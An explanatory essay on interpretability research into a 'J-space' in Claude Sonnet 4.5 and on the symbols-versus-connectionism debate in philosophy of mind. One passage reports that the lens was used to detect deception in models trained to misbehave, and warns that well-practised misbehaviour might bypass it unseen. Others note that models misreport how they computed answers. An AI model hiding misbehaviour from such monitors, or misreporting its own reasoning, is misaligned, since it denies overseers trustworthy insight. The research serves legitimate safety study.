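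"Spanish" appeared in the J-lens list about equally often in all these tasks, although the model relied on it in only some of them. So a word in the list, like a successful probe, doesn't show that the model is using that state for the task.

In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 used information that appeared in the J-space only when the model had to report it. The model can continue a text with lines of a fixed width, which requires tracking the number of characters in a line. While it did this, no numbers appeared in the J-lens list, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the model answered "46", or "65" after the swap.

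### What a model loses without the J-space

The researchers then deleted the ten strongest J-space word directions at each token across a range of layers, sparing those for words the model was about to say. Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently, classified the sentiment of a text, answered multiple-choice questions and found answers in a passage. With the widest range of layers, its accuracy on questions with a hidden step dropped to nearly zero. Its performance at summarising, translating, completing analogies and writing sonnets fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5.

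The results on mathematical word problems are consistent with this. The deletion hurt the model's performance much less when it could write out its working than when it had to answer directly, presumably because it didn't have to hold intermediate results in the J-space once it had written them down.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the surviving abilities as automatic and the lost ones as flexible, but the boundary is hard to predict. Anthropic's summary lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't need the J-space, yet the model also did badly on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The researchers suggest that a task could be defined as automatic if it doesn't need the J-space, but then it would be true by definition, not a finding, that automatic tasks bypass it. They acknowledge that they can't tell in advance whether a new task will use the J-space.

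### What the lens misses

The J-lens can identify only concepts that have a single token. It registers "blackmail" as "black", and a reader has to recognise "prompt" and "injection" as parts of one idea. Gurnee and colleagues tried to get around this by averaging activations from passages that lead up to a given word. Their lens could find "photosynthesis" where the J-lens found only "phot", but, like the tuned lens, it sometimes skipped the intermediate steps and showed the answer.

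Like a list of sparse autoencoder features, the J-lens list also leaves out how the concepts fit together.

In roughly the first third of the layers, the J-lens's word lists are mostly noise. The model may not yet have formed anything it could put into words, or these layers may be too far from the output for the J-lens to read. Even in the middle layers, some lists make no sense to the researchers, who also don't know what mechanism lets a state into the J-space. They have used the lens to find words for deception in models trained to misbehave, but finding no such words would not rule out misbehaviour, since well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the J-space as writing Spanish prose does.

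### Is it a global workspace?

The researchers designed many of these tests around global workspace theory, an account of consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised systems that work in parallel without our awareness, and we become conscious of a piece of information when it enters a small shared workspace that broadcasts it to all of these systems. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of the theory, call the discovery of the J-space "a landmark in consciousness research".

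Dehaene and Naccache see several similarities. The J-space holds what the model can report, its capacity is limited, and many parts of the network can use its contents. About 25 word directions are active at once, which first seemed too many to them because people can hold only three or four items in working memory, but many of those words are aspects of the same idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time across all the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer.

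They were less sure about ignition, the sudden, all-or-none way in which information enters the human workspace. After reading their first draft, the Anthropic team blended the starting vectors of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activation reflected the proportions of the blend. From about 38 per cent of the way through the model, it settled on one country or the other. The J-space part settled somewhat sooner and more sharply than the rest. The result fits ignition, though it doesn't show that entry into the J-space causes the activation to settle on one country.

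Loops of activity sustain the brain's workspace, while a transformer processes each token in a single pass, although it can feed its output back in as text. Dehaene and Naccache add that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations, and doubt that it has a sense of a continuous self.

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, divide the claim into three. The weakest is that a model can report some of its states and reason flexibly with them. They think the evidence for this is strong. A stronger claim is that these states form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what effects it has. They find the evidence for this suggestive but inconclusive. The strongest is that this stream also connects separate specialised modules, as the theory says it does in the brain. The experiments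 did not look for such modules.

Their worry about unity comes partly from the J-lens method. Gurnee and colleagues found that the network's MLPs amplify J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones, and took this as a sign of broadcasting. But the J-lens selects directions for their effects on later output, so we should expect them to be influential even if each works through its own mechanism.

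The commentators also disagree about how much a workspace would show about consciousness. Philosophers distinguish access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning and report, from phenomenal consciousness, which a state has if there is something it is like to be in it. Dehaene and Naccache expect that once scientists understand access consciousness, phenomenal consciousness will need no separate explanation. Butlin and colleagues call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness that mechanistic interpretability has yet found in language models, but remain highly uncertain whether the models have experiences. Conscious experience might, for example, require living cells or a body to regulate.

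### A partial replication

Nanda is persuaded that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives partial access to it, but he takes no firm position on the comparison with the brain. He, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights, using only 25 passages to build the lens.

The replication on Qwen had mixed results. Swapping the item the model had thought of had a weak effect in the right direction, and instructions to hold something in mind worked moderately well. Tests with hidden steps in another language succeeded, but those on planned rhymes and arithmetic failed, perhaps because Qwen is a weaker model or because of mistakes in the replication.

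On factual questions with a hidden step, swapping the step changed the answer, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy. If the directions for "France" and "Paris" are closely related, a model could get from champagne to Paris without first identifying France. The separate depths that Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude are evidence against this shortcut in that model, but the Qwen experiment can't rule it out.

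Some Chinese tokens in Qwen's vocabulary stand for a whole phrase. The team found tokens meaning "what does it mean" in the J-lens list after ambiguous sentences, such as "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." When they pushed the activations away from these tokens' directions, the model was less likely to notice the pun and more likely to praise eggs as a breakfast. This preliminary result suggests that the J-space can hold information about what the model is trying to do, as well as what it is processing.

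### Can we believe what a model says about itself?

A language model could describe its inner states plausibly just by imitating how people describe theirs. To test whether a model's reports reflect its actual internal states, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked what it noticed. When they added the "lightning" direction while the model was reading the question, it reported a thought about lightning. The model named the injected concept in most of its reports, but it did not start saying "lightning" elsewhere in its answer. Adding only the part of a concept vector outside the J-space seldom led the model to report the concept, even at several times the strength.

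They also switched off the 1 per cent of attention heads in the middle layers that were best at copying J-space content from one position to another. The highest rate of correct reports fell from 54 per cent to 9 per cent, while switching off random heads did not lower it. The reports therefore depended on an internal state and on a particular route from that state to the answer, which imitation alone would not explain.

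However, a model can name a state more easily than it can identify the state's source. Without injecting anything, the researchers began the model's answer with a claim to have detected a thought. The most likely next word was "elephant", which had been in the J-lens list while the model read the question. Saying "elephant" would have correctly reported the contents of the J-space but wrongly implied that the thought had been injected.

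Reports about how a model reached an answer are even less trustworthy, because much of the computation happens outside the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache recall earlier research at Anthropic in which a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it actually added them. In the new experiments, Sonnet 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. Swapping the intermediate result, 21, changed the final answer, but swapping 4 or 17 had essentially no effect, so the first addition seems to have happened where the model could not report on it.

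When some J-space content was removed, the model used flatter, more mechanical language to describe both its own stream of consciousness and a person waiting for bad news. The J-space evidently supports vivid descriptions of experience in general, so vividness is not a sign that the model is describing an experience of its own.

The J-space also does not show what attitude a model takes to its contents. When a model was told to imagine that some JavaScript code was written in Python, its J-space contained "python", but a probe on the rest of the activation still indicated that the code was not Python. The word alone would not show whether the model believed that the code was Python or was only supposing it.

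Finally, a model may leave out something it could have reported. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. They later began the model's answer for it with the option it had rejected, and "BUT" then appeared strongly in the J-lens list. The model still argued for the rejected option in 88 per cent of cases, and it never argued for the one it had originally preferred.

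## Does thought require symbols?

A J-lens list containing "John", "loves" and "Mary" could come from the thought that John loves Mary or the thought that Mary loves John. Anything that can have both thoughts needs some way to keep track of who loves whom. Classicists think this takes symbols, which a system combines by rules that depend only on the symbols' form. In a similar way, a pupil can solve an equation for x without knowing what x stands for. The dispute over this view began long before language models and was mainly about the human mind.

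### Thinking as the manipulation of symbols

In 1976, the computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis, which holds that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Such a system contains physical patterns, called symbols, which it joins into larger expressions, and processes that create, copy, change and destroy those expressions. The hypothesis implies that a big enough symbol system with the right organisation will be intelligent, and that anything intelligent, including a person, will turn out to be a symbol system.

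They meant this as an empirical claim. In the 1950s they and Cliff Shaw had written the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. They had also compared a later program's steps with transcripts of people thinking aloud over logic problems, and found many of the same moves in both.

An intelligent neural network would refute the hypothesis's claim that intelligence requires manipulating symbols, unless the network itself manipulated symbols at some level of description. "Symbol" needs a fairly strict meaning here, because if every number in a machine counted as a symbol, any digital machine would be a symbol system, and we would learn almost nothing about minds from the hypothesis.

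Jerry Fodor applied a similar idea to psychology in *The Language of Thought* (1975). He argued that people think in an inner language, which can't be English or any other public language because infants and animals think too. On this view, to believe that it is raining is to have an inner sentence that means *it is raining* and functions as a belief, guiding inference and action. To want rain is to have the same sentence function as a desire.

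The inner language was supposed to explain how a physical process can be rational. A machine can respond to a sentence's shape, though not directly to its meaning. Suppose it follows the rule "from anything of the form P & Q, write P". If the first sentence is true, the second must be true too, even though the machine used only their shapes. Fodor also argued that people can't learn radically new concepts, but one can accept an inner language without accepting that.

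### Two machines that infer A from "A and B"

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn used the language of thought to argue against neural networks as models of the mind. They agreed with connectionists that minds contain representations but disagreed about whether those representations have meaningful parts. They explained this disagreement by comparing two simple machines.

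Two machines can infer A from A & B in different ways. One is a network in which a node for *A and B* activates a node for *A*. The other has a tape and follows the rule that P can be inferred from P & Q. The expression "A & B" on the tape contains the expression "A" as a part, but the network's node for *A and B* has no such part. Only the label that a researcher gives the node has parts, and the network would run the same way with a different label.

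The tape machine can use the same rule to infer "C or D" from "(C or D) & (E or F)", while the network would need more nodes and another connection. Replacing each node with a pattern of activity over many units would not change this, because such a pattern could stand for *A and B* without any part of it standing for *A*.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a mind, like any classical machine, could have its rules built into its wiring instead of written down, as long as the expressions it works on have parts and its processes respond to how those parts fit together.

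### The argument from systematicity

Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Given enough time and memory, people could think an unlimited number of different thoughts. This is called productivity.
2. A brain is finite, so it must build these thoughts from a limited stock of parts.
3. Thought is also systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can think that Mary loves John.
4. This is not a coincidence. A traveller with a phrase book might be able to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have gaps like this.
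5. Shared parts would explain systematicity. If both thoughts about John and Mary consist of the same parts, and each part means the same in both, then a mind that can build one can build the other.
6. A network whose states have no meaningful parts does not explain it, because such a network could have a node for one thought and none for the other.
7. An engineer could build a network whose states do have such parts and whose processes respond to them. But that network would be a symbol system made of units, and its symbols would explain how it thinks.
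8. So networks either fail to explain productivity and systematicity, or merely implement a symbol system.

The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland rejected the first step. They pointed out that people can hardly understand "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", although it is grammatical. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that such sentences overload memory, and that people do better with pencil and paper. People also find other nested sentences easy, such as "This is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat". Still, the main argument doesn't depend on thought being unlimited, because systematicity appears even in short, ordinary thoughts.

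Connectionists could try to avoid the sixth step by using features such as *John-as-lover* and *Mary-as-beloved*. But *John-as-lover* and *John-as-beloved* would then be two separate features, and the network would relate them no more closely than it relates either one to *has a handle*. This would not explain why anyone who has one also has the other.

Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object to the idea that networks implement symbols. The computers of the 1980s were networks of switches at one level and symbol systems at another. But Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that a theory of implementation would leave classical psychology unchanged, just as a model of the molecules in rocks does not replace geology.

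Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that many connectionists had already tried to give networks structured representations. If so, structure does not separate connectionists from classicists, and it matters a great deal whether a network can have structure without being a classical machine.

### Smolensky's two levels

The connectionist Paul Smolensky believed that thought could occur without symbols. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) distinguishes a conceptual level, where we describe thinking in terms of concepts such as *coffee*, from a finer, subconceptual level. Single units belong to the finer level, and a network needs many of them to represent what a classical model represents with one symbol. The units influence one another through many "soft" constraints, which the network balances against each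 other and can break. The result can look like strict rule-following at the conceptual level.

In an ordinary computer, the program describes exactly what the machine does, and an engineer can ignore the transistors unless one breaks. Smolensky argued that symbolic descriptions of the mind are only approximately true. He compared them to Newton's mechanics, which works well for large objects, although quantum mechanics describes the underlying processes more accurately. When people depart from the symbolic rules, only a description of the underlying processes would explain why. So a network could have symbolic structure without merely implementing a symbol system.

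Smolensky also suggested that a concept may vary with its context. The difference between the patterns for a can with coffee and a can without it might represent ground coffee, while the same difference for a tree would represent something that grows on branches. Fodor and Pylyshyn saw this as a step towards denying that meanings combine in any regular way. Anyone who knows that something is a brown cow can conclude that it is brown, which is hard to explain unless "brown" means roughly the same thing in both places. Both points seem right for some words, so a good theory has to allow both stable meanings and meanings that shift with context.

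Smolensky admitted that it was "far from clear" whether networks had enough computational power for advanced thinking. They would at least need a way to represent a sentence.

### Working out who loves whom

Suppose a network represents John by the vector (1, 0) and Mary by (0, 1). Adding the two gives (1, 1) whether John loves Mary or Mary loves John. To distinguish these cases, the network also has to represent the roles and connect each person to the right one, which is known as binding.

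Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, developed a general method for this, in work that began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. We give each role a vector of its own, here (1, 0) for the agent, who does the loving, and (0, 1) for the patient, who is loved. To bind a person to a role, we multiply every number in the person's vector by every number in the role's vector. The result is a grid of numbers called a tensor product, written with the sign ⊗. We then add up the grids for all the bindings:

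| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| John ⊗ agent | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Mary ⊗ patient | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| **Sum: John loves Mary** | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Mary ⊗ agent | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| John ⊗ patient | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| **Sum: Mary loves John** | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

The first sum is the identity matrix, and the second has the same rows in the opposite order. To find out who loves, we multiply each row by the agent vector (1, 0), number by number, and add up the products in that row. This gives (1, 0), the vector for John, for the first matrix and (0, 1), the vector for Mary, for the second. We could include the verb by giving "loves" a vector and a role too.

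With such simple vectors, each number in the grid stands for one pairing, such as *John as agent*, which looks like the separate features that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised. But the method works just as well if every vector is a pattern over many units, and every unit then takes part in every binding. The method also builds every pairing in the same way from the same set of vectors, so *John as agent* and *John as patient* are related through the vector for John.

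The roles need not be at right angles either. If the patient vector is (0.6, 0.8), "John loves Mary" has the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying by the agent vector gives (1, 0.6), which is John with some of Mary mixed in. Multiplying by (1, −0.75) instead gives (1, 0), which is John alone. Smolensky explains in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* that such a vector exists for every role if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. As a network takes on more roles, they become harder to tell apart, so its performance gradually declines.

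The main drawback is size. If each person takes 100 numbers and each role takes 10, one binding takes 1,000 numbers. In "Sue thinks that John loves Mary", John is the agent of the loving, and the loving is the content of Sue's thought, so his binding needs two roles and takes 10,000 numbers. Later researchers found ways to compress such products to a fixed size, but the compression adds some noise.

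### Are the parts really there?

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990), Fodor and McLaughlin argued that encoding a thought as a matrix does not give it the right kind of parts. When a classical machine writes "John loves Mary", it also writes "John". When a network activates the matrix for "John loves Mary", the vector for John need not be active anywhere. We can calculate that vector from the matrix, but a vector that isn't active can't cause anything, so it can't explain how the system thinks.

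The identity matrix illustrates the problem. It is the sum of John ⊗ agent and Mary ⊗ patient as we defined them, but it is also the sum of (0.6, 0.8) ⊗ (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) ⊗ (0.8, −0.6), and there are infinitely many other ways to split it. Nothing in the matrix makes one split the correct one. The letters on a classical machine's tape don't seem to have this problem.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1990 that a representation can have structure without containing its parts, as long as there are reliable procedures for building it from those parts and for recovering them. For example, let John be 1 and Mary be 2, and encode a sentence as 2 to the power of the agent's number times 3 to the power of the patient's number. "John loves Mary" becomes 2¹ × 3² = 18, and "Mary loves John" becomes 2² × 3¹ = 12. No part of a row of 18 dots stands for John, but factorising 18 shows that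 he is the agent.

This shows that the information is there, but the objection was about causes. In an earlier paper on this debate, Chalmers gave an experimental counterexample. He trained one network to compress sentences into distributed patterns and another to turn the pattern for an active sentence into the pattern for its passive form. The second network worked on the whole pattern at once, without first extracting the words, and succeeded on sentences outside its training set. Its processing was therefore sensitive to structure even though the sentence's parts were never separately present.

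Interventions could test whether a component of a network's activity affects its later processing. If we subtracted John ⊗ agent, added Sue ⊗ agent, and the network then drew the right conclusions about Sue, that would be strong evidence that the component for John had been affecting its conclusions. Such tests would also help us choose between different ways of splitting a matrix, because later processing may respond as predicted to changes along one set of vectors but not another. Whether the objection holds would then depend on the particular network, so it wouldn't be a reason to reject distributed structure in general.

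Classicists were not persuaded. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails, but that the supposed counterexamples, including Smolensky's, do not refute their conclusion. *On being systematically connectionist* reports that no major supporter of the classical view had conceded in print that connectionists had explained systematicity. Smolensky wrote a further 67-page reply, and McLaughlin (1997) answered only part of it in *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture*.

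### Could a classical mind be unsystematic?

Fodor and McLaughlin also argued that if systematicity is a law of psychology, a theory has to explain why minds must be systematic, not just show that a network can be. Someone could build a network that uses tensor products to represent "John loves Mary" but never forms "Mary loves John."

Someone could also build a classical machine with the same gap. Consider a machine with these three rules:

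sentence → subject + "loves" + object

subject → "John"; object → "Mary"

A machine can use symbols with parts and still be able to write only "John loves Mary". To make it systematic, we have to add that the same names can be subjects and objects. Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed this in their own explanation, which starts by supposing that "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases and that a noun phrase can stand on either side of the verb. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa developed this criticism at length. Hadley, a computer scientist, likewise argued that classical systems are no better than others at meeting Fodor and McLaughlin's demand that systematicity be necessary.

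Classicists can reply that a classical machine naturally reuses symbols, and that the gap in the example is artificial. This gives their theory an advantage over a network with one node for each thought. The advantage is much smaller over a network that binds people to roles, because such a network reuses a vector in several bindings just as naturally. Both accounts still need evolution or learning to explain why the mind ended up with a general set of rules or bindings.

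### How systematic is thought?

McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, notes that some critics rejected the claim that thought is systematic and others said they did not understand it. He defends the claim by trying to define it more carefully.

The idea that concepts can be freely recombined certainly needs limits. We can say "the child is sleeping", "the child is asleep" and "the sleeping child", but "the asleep child" sounds wrong, so words with similar meanings are not always interchangeable. This may be only a quirk of English, since we can easily understand what "the asleep child" would mean. It is less clear whether anyone can think that the number seven loves Mary, or only say it.

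Animals are a harder test of the argument. Fodor and Pylyshyn were "prepared to bet" that an animal able to pick out a picture of a square larger than a triangle could also learn to pick out the reverse. They allowed for exceptions, such as an animal that recognises a predator's outline as a single whole. But a monkey that understands that a leopard is hunting it may be unable to think of itself hunting the leopard. If such gaps are common, animal minds are less systematic than the argument requires.

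Human reasoning also depends on its subject matter. In a well-known experiment, people see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and decide which to turn over to test the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Most people choose wrongly. When the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age, most people choose correctly, although the two problems have the same logical form.

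A classicist can say that people have general rules but often fail to apply them because of limited memory or attention. A connectionist can say that people are only approximately systematic. Counting mistakes is a poor way to decide between these explanations, since both predict some. The connectionist needs to predict which mistakes people make, and the classicist needs evidence for the memory limits that doesn't come from the mistakes. Even so, the case of John and Mary seems secure for adult humans, and any theory of how they think has to account for it.

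### Robots and steam engines

Smolensky rejected the idea that thinking is mostly symbol manipulation, but he accepted that minds contain representations. Rodney Brooks, who built robots at MIT, was more radical. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, he argued that much intelligent behaviour needs no internal model of the world, because a robot can look at the world again instead of consulting a stored model.

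Brooks's laboratory built a robot called Herbert that collected empty drink cans from offices. It had no central plan. The arm began to reach when sensors showed that the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed when something interrupted a beam of light between its fingers. The robot's parts did not need to send each other a signal that it had found a can.

Van Gelder found another example in the governor that James Watt used to keep a steam engine at a steady speed. We might expect such a device to measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate a correction and adjust a valve. Watt's governor instead has a spindle that the engine turns, with a weighted arm on each side. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the valve through a system of levers. The angle θ of the arms changes according to

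θ″ = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′

where θ′ and θ″ are the speed and acceleration of the arms, ω is the engine's speed, n depends on the gears, g is gravity, l is the length of the arms and r is friction. If the engine runs steadily and the arms have swung outwards, they settle where cos θ = g/(l(nω)²), so a faster engine holds them higher. But the arms also control the valve and hence the engine, so θ and ω constantly affect each other. Van Gelder argued that this relationship is too subtle to describe as the arms representing the speed, and that minds might work in a similar way.

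The philosopher William Bechtel replied that the angle of the governor's arms does represent the engine's speed. The angle carries information about the speed, and the valve uses that information to correct it. Watt also designed the arms for this purpose, so if rust holds them too low, we can say that they indicate the wrong speed. The governor therefore seems to have a representation by the tests of information, use and possible error. But it has no symbols, because its parts don't combine into something like a sentence.

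Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued in 1994 that some tasks are "representation-hungry". Some of these involve things that can't be perceived because they are absent, as when someone plans next year's holiday or wonders what would have happened if the train had been late. Others involve abstract properties. Someone gathering all the valuable objects in a house must treat a painting, a coin and a signed letter alike, although they have no look or feel in common.

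Herbert's methods don't help with such tasks, though they may well explain much of everyday movement. People can use diaries and diagrams for part of the work, but someone still has to interpret them. So there is good reason to think minds use internal states to stand in for absent and abstract things. Those states need not be like sentences, because a map can also stand in for a distant city.

### The language of thought in 2023

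Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum argued in *The Best Game in Town* (2023) that evidence for a language of thought had been building up across psychology. They listed six properties of language-like representations rather than relying mainly on systematicity.

| Property | What it means |
|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | A representation has separate parts, and one can change or disappear while the others stay |
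| Role-filler independence | *John* is the same element whether he loves or is loved |
| Predicate-argument structure | The mind can apply a property such as *is red* to a particular thing |
| Logical operators | There are elements for *not*, *or*, *if* and so on |
| Inferential promiscuity | The mind can use a representation in many kinds of reasoning, whatever first produced it |
| Abstract conceptual content | *Dog* covers all dogs, however they look or sound |

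No single property is essential. Quilty-Dunn and his co-authors claim that the properties tend to occur together, and that a language of thought would explain why. They look for these properties in perception, in infants and animals, and in fast, automatic thinking, where people are least likely to just be talking to themselves in English.

Some evidence comes from experiments on how people track moving objects. People see a word in a box, the box moves, and a picture then appears in it. They respond faster if the picture shows what the word named. The mind seems to have attached an abstract category to that particular object, which fits several of the six properties.

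Another comes from a task with four cups. An experimenter hides one treat in one of the first two cups and another in one of the last two, then shows that the first cup is empty. Anyone who reasons "the first or the second, not the first, so the second" should choose the second cup, since each of the last two has only an even chance of containing a treat. Baboons chose the second cup more often than chance.

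Many researchers published replies alongside the paper. The developmental psychologist Susan Carey questioned whether animals and infants use mental symbols for logical words in tasks like this. A baboon might imagine a treat in one cup, then imagine it in the other when the first turns out to be empty, without any mental symbol that means *or*. The philosopher Ned Block accepted that the working memory fed by perception has a language-like structure, but argued that perception itself is more like a picture. If Block is right, the experiments with moving objects support a language of thought in working memory but not in perception.

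The list may also make the hypothesis too easy to confirm. If no property is essential, a defender can count whichever ones are found as support. The testable claim is that the properties occur together, so the most useful evidence would be a case where one property predicts others that nobody had yet tested for.

The six properties also do not require a classical machine. A tensor product has role-filler independence, because it uses the same vector for John in every role. Whether it has discrete constituents depends on what it takes for a part to be present, on which Smolensky disagrees with Fodor and McLaughlin. Evidence that human thought has a language-like structure therefore does not settle how the brain implements that structure, and a network might implement it too. Researchers have found binding mechanisms in trained transformers, but Millière and Buckner consider it an open question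 whether these amount to a language of thought.

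## Have trained networks learned to handle symbols?

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks either fail to be systematic or succeed only by implementing a symbol system. Neither side of the debate had large trained networks to examine at the time. Researchers can now test how transformers handle new combinations and look inside them for the mechanism.

A network that handles symbols should perform the same operation whatever the symbols stand for, and the symbols should keep their identity when the network recombines them.

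Correct behaviour alone can't establish that a network has learned to handle symbols. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, imagine a language with only four sentences: *a* loves *a*, *a* loves *b*, *b* loves *a* and *b* loves *b*. A mind could store these as a list of four unanalysed items and never make a mistake, but the list wouldn't explain why every speaker has all four. Failures are more informative. As *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) points out, the first half of the dilemma predicts that networks will do worse than people on tasks that require new combinations of familiar parts.

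### Holding back combinations

This prediction is hard to test on a large language model, because its training text contains almost every construction in the language. Researchers therefore train networks on small artificial datasets and leave some combinations out. For example, a network might see "hedgehog" only as a subject during training and then have to interpret a sentence in which it is the object. This tests whether the network can combine a known word with a known structure. A harder test requires a structure missing from training, such as "the cake on the table in the kitchen" for a network that has seen only one "on" or "in" phrase at a time.

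According to Millière and Buckner, standard transformers are nearly perfect at the first kind of test and fail almost completely at the second. In one test of new structures, the training sentences attach phrases such as "on the table" only to grammatical objects, and the network must then handle one attached to a subject.

Some of these failures may come from the design of the test. If such phrases modify only objects during training, they also tend to come late in the sentence, so a network can learn the position instead of the structure. Millière and Buckner report that when researchers removed accidental patterns of this kind without changing what the sentences meant, standard transformers did significantly better. They also cite models that were trained only on sentences in which the subject stood next to its verb, but still made verbs agree with subjects many words away.

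### A network trained on thousands of small languages

Lake and Baroni (2023) made the best-known attempt to meet the challenge in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They invented a language whose words stand for coloured circles or for ways of arranging them. In one version, "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. "Fep" repeats the circle before it three times, "blicket" puts the circle after it between two copies of the circle before it, and "kiki" swaps what is on either side of it. So "wif blicket dax" means green, red, green, and "wif blicket dax kiki lug" means blue, green, red, green.

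Twenty-five people studied 14 examples and then interpreted 10 new phrases. They gave exactly the right answer 80.7 per cent of the time, and 72.5 per cent of the time when the answer was longer than any they had studied.

The network was an ordinary transformer with about 1.4 million weights. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 small languages of this kind, each with its own rules. Each input contained some examples from one language and a phrase to interpret, so the network had to work out the rules from the examples. They call this meta-learning for compositionality. They then kept the weights fixed and tested the network on a language that was not in its training data. It was right 82.4 per cent of the time, and 77.8 per cent on longer answers. The best version of the network made no mistakes when it always gave its most likely answer instead of sampling.

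Lake and Baroni wanted to model human errors as well as successes, so their training data included the kinds of wrong answers people give, at about the human rate. This makes the network's close match with people less surprising. The perfect score is better evidence of systematicity. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* gives some further support. Its network learned from a range of tasks in a similar way and could then handle combinations of colours and animals that were missing from its examples.

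Lake and Baroni also tried their method on two standard benchmarks. In one, "jump" appears in the training data only by itself, and the network later has to carry out commands such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice". An ordinary transformer got more than 99 per cent of these wrong, so transformers don't always cope well with new words. The new training method cut the error rate to 0.22 per cent, but the error rate was 100 per cent on commands that needed longer outputs and on three kinds of new sentence structure. Lake and Baroni accept that their method doesn't automatically extend to kinds of generalisation that the network has not practised.

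### Small changes that break it

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct answers, which had the best claim to be systematic. They kept the same study examples, generated 100 new phrases at random and tried each phrase with every assignment of colours to words. The network got 51 phrases right under every assignment, 24 under only some and 25 under none.

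The network succeeded on phrases of the form "X surround X after X thrice", where X is a colour word it had seen only by itself, but it often failed when the first X was replaced with a more familiar colour word. Its success also depended on which colour was new, which should make no difference to a system that manipulates symbols by their form. With the examples in a fixed order, it got 62 per cent right when the new colour was green and 16 per cent when it was yellow.

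The network also had trouble with numbers of repetitions it had not seen in training. Every training rule had produced between two and eight circles, and the network could not learn a word that meant "repeat nine times", or even one that meant "repeat once". Goodale and Mascarenhas then trained new versions without any rule that produced four circles. These versions could not reliably learn to repeat something four times, although they had practised with three and five.

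Nobody gave these variations to people, who might also make some of the mistakes. But it would be very strange if someone could learn to repeat something three or five times but not four. The results are therefore strong evidence against the claim that this network acquired general rules. They are weaker evidence about larger networks with broader training. Lake and Baroni reported in 2023 that GPT-4 got only 58 per cent of their task right, but much better models have since replaced it.

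Goodale and Mascarenhas add, much as Fodor and McLaughlin did, that even perfect scores would not explain systematicity. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) likewise takes the original challenge to be about representations. To meet that challenge, researchers have to find out how a network gets its answers.

### Keeping Greg in Italy

Suppose a model reads "Greg lives in Italy. Laura lives in France." To say where Greg lives, it has to connect Greg with Italy and not with France. It can't rely on its weights for this, because the information is only in the text it has just read.

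Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models solve this problem by adding a kind of tag. At the word "Italy", the activation is roughly the sum of a vector for Italy and a vector that marks the first pair. At "France", it is the sum of a vector for France and one that marks the second pair:

h(Italy) = v(Italy) + a₁

h(France) = v(France) + a₂

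The activations at "Greg" and "Laura" contain tags, e₁ and e₂, that each pair with a country's tag. To answer where Greg lives, the model retrieves the country whose tag pairs with e₁.

If this is right, swapping the tags should move Greg to France. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference a₂ − a₁ by subtracting the activation at the first country from the activation at the second in several hundred texts and averaging the results, so that the particular countries cancelled out. They then added this difference at "Italy" and subtracted it at "France":

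h(Italy) + (a₂ − a₁) = v(Italy) + a₂

The text was unchanged, but the model now answered as if Greg lived in France and Laura in Italy. In tests on a LLaMA model with about 30 billion weights, accuracy judged by the original text fell from at least 99 per cent to at most 3 per cent. Swapping the tags on the names instead had the same effect. Swapping both sets of tags restored accuracy to at least 97 per cent, as expected, because Greg's tag then matched Italy's again. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

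These results bear on Fodor and McLaughlin's objection that the parts of a distributed representation are not really there and so can't cause anything. When the experimenters changed one part, the tag, and left the other alone, the answers changed to match. The vector for Italy still stood for Italy when they attached it to someone else.

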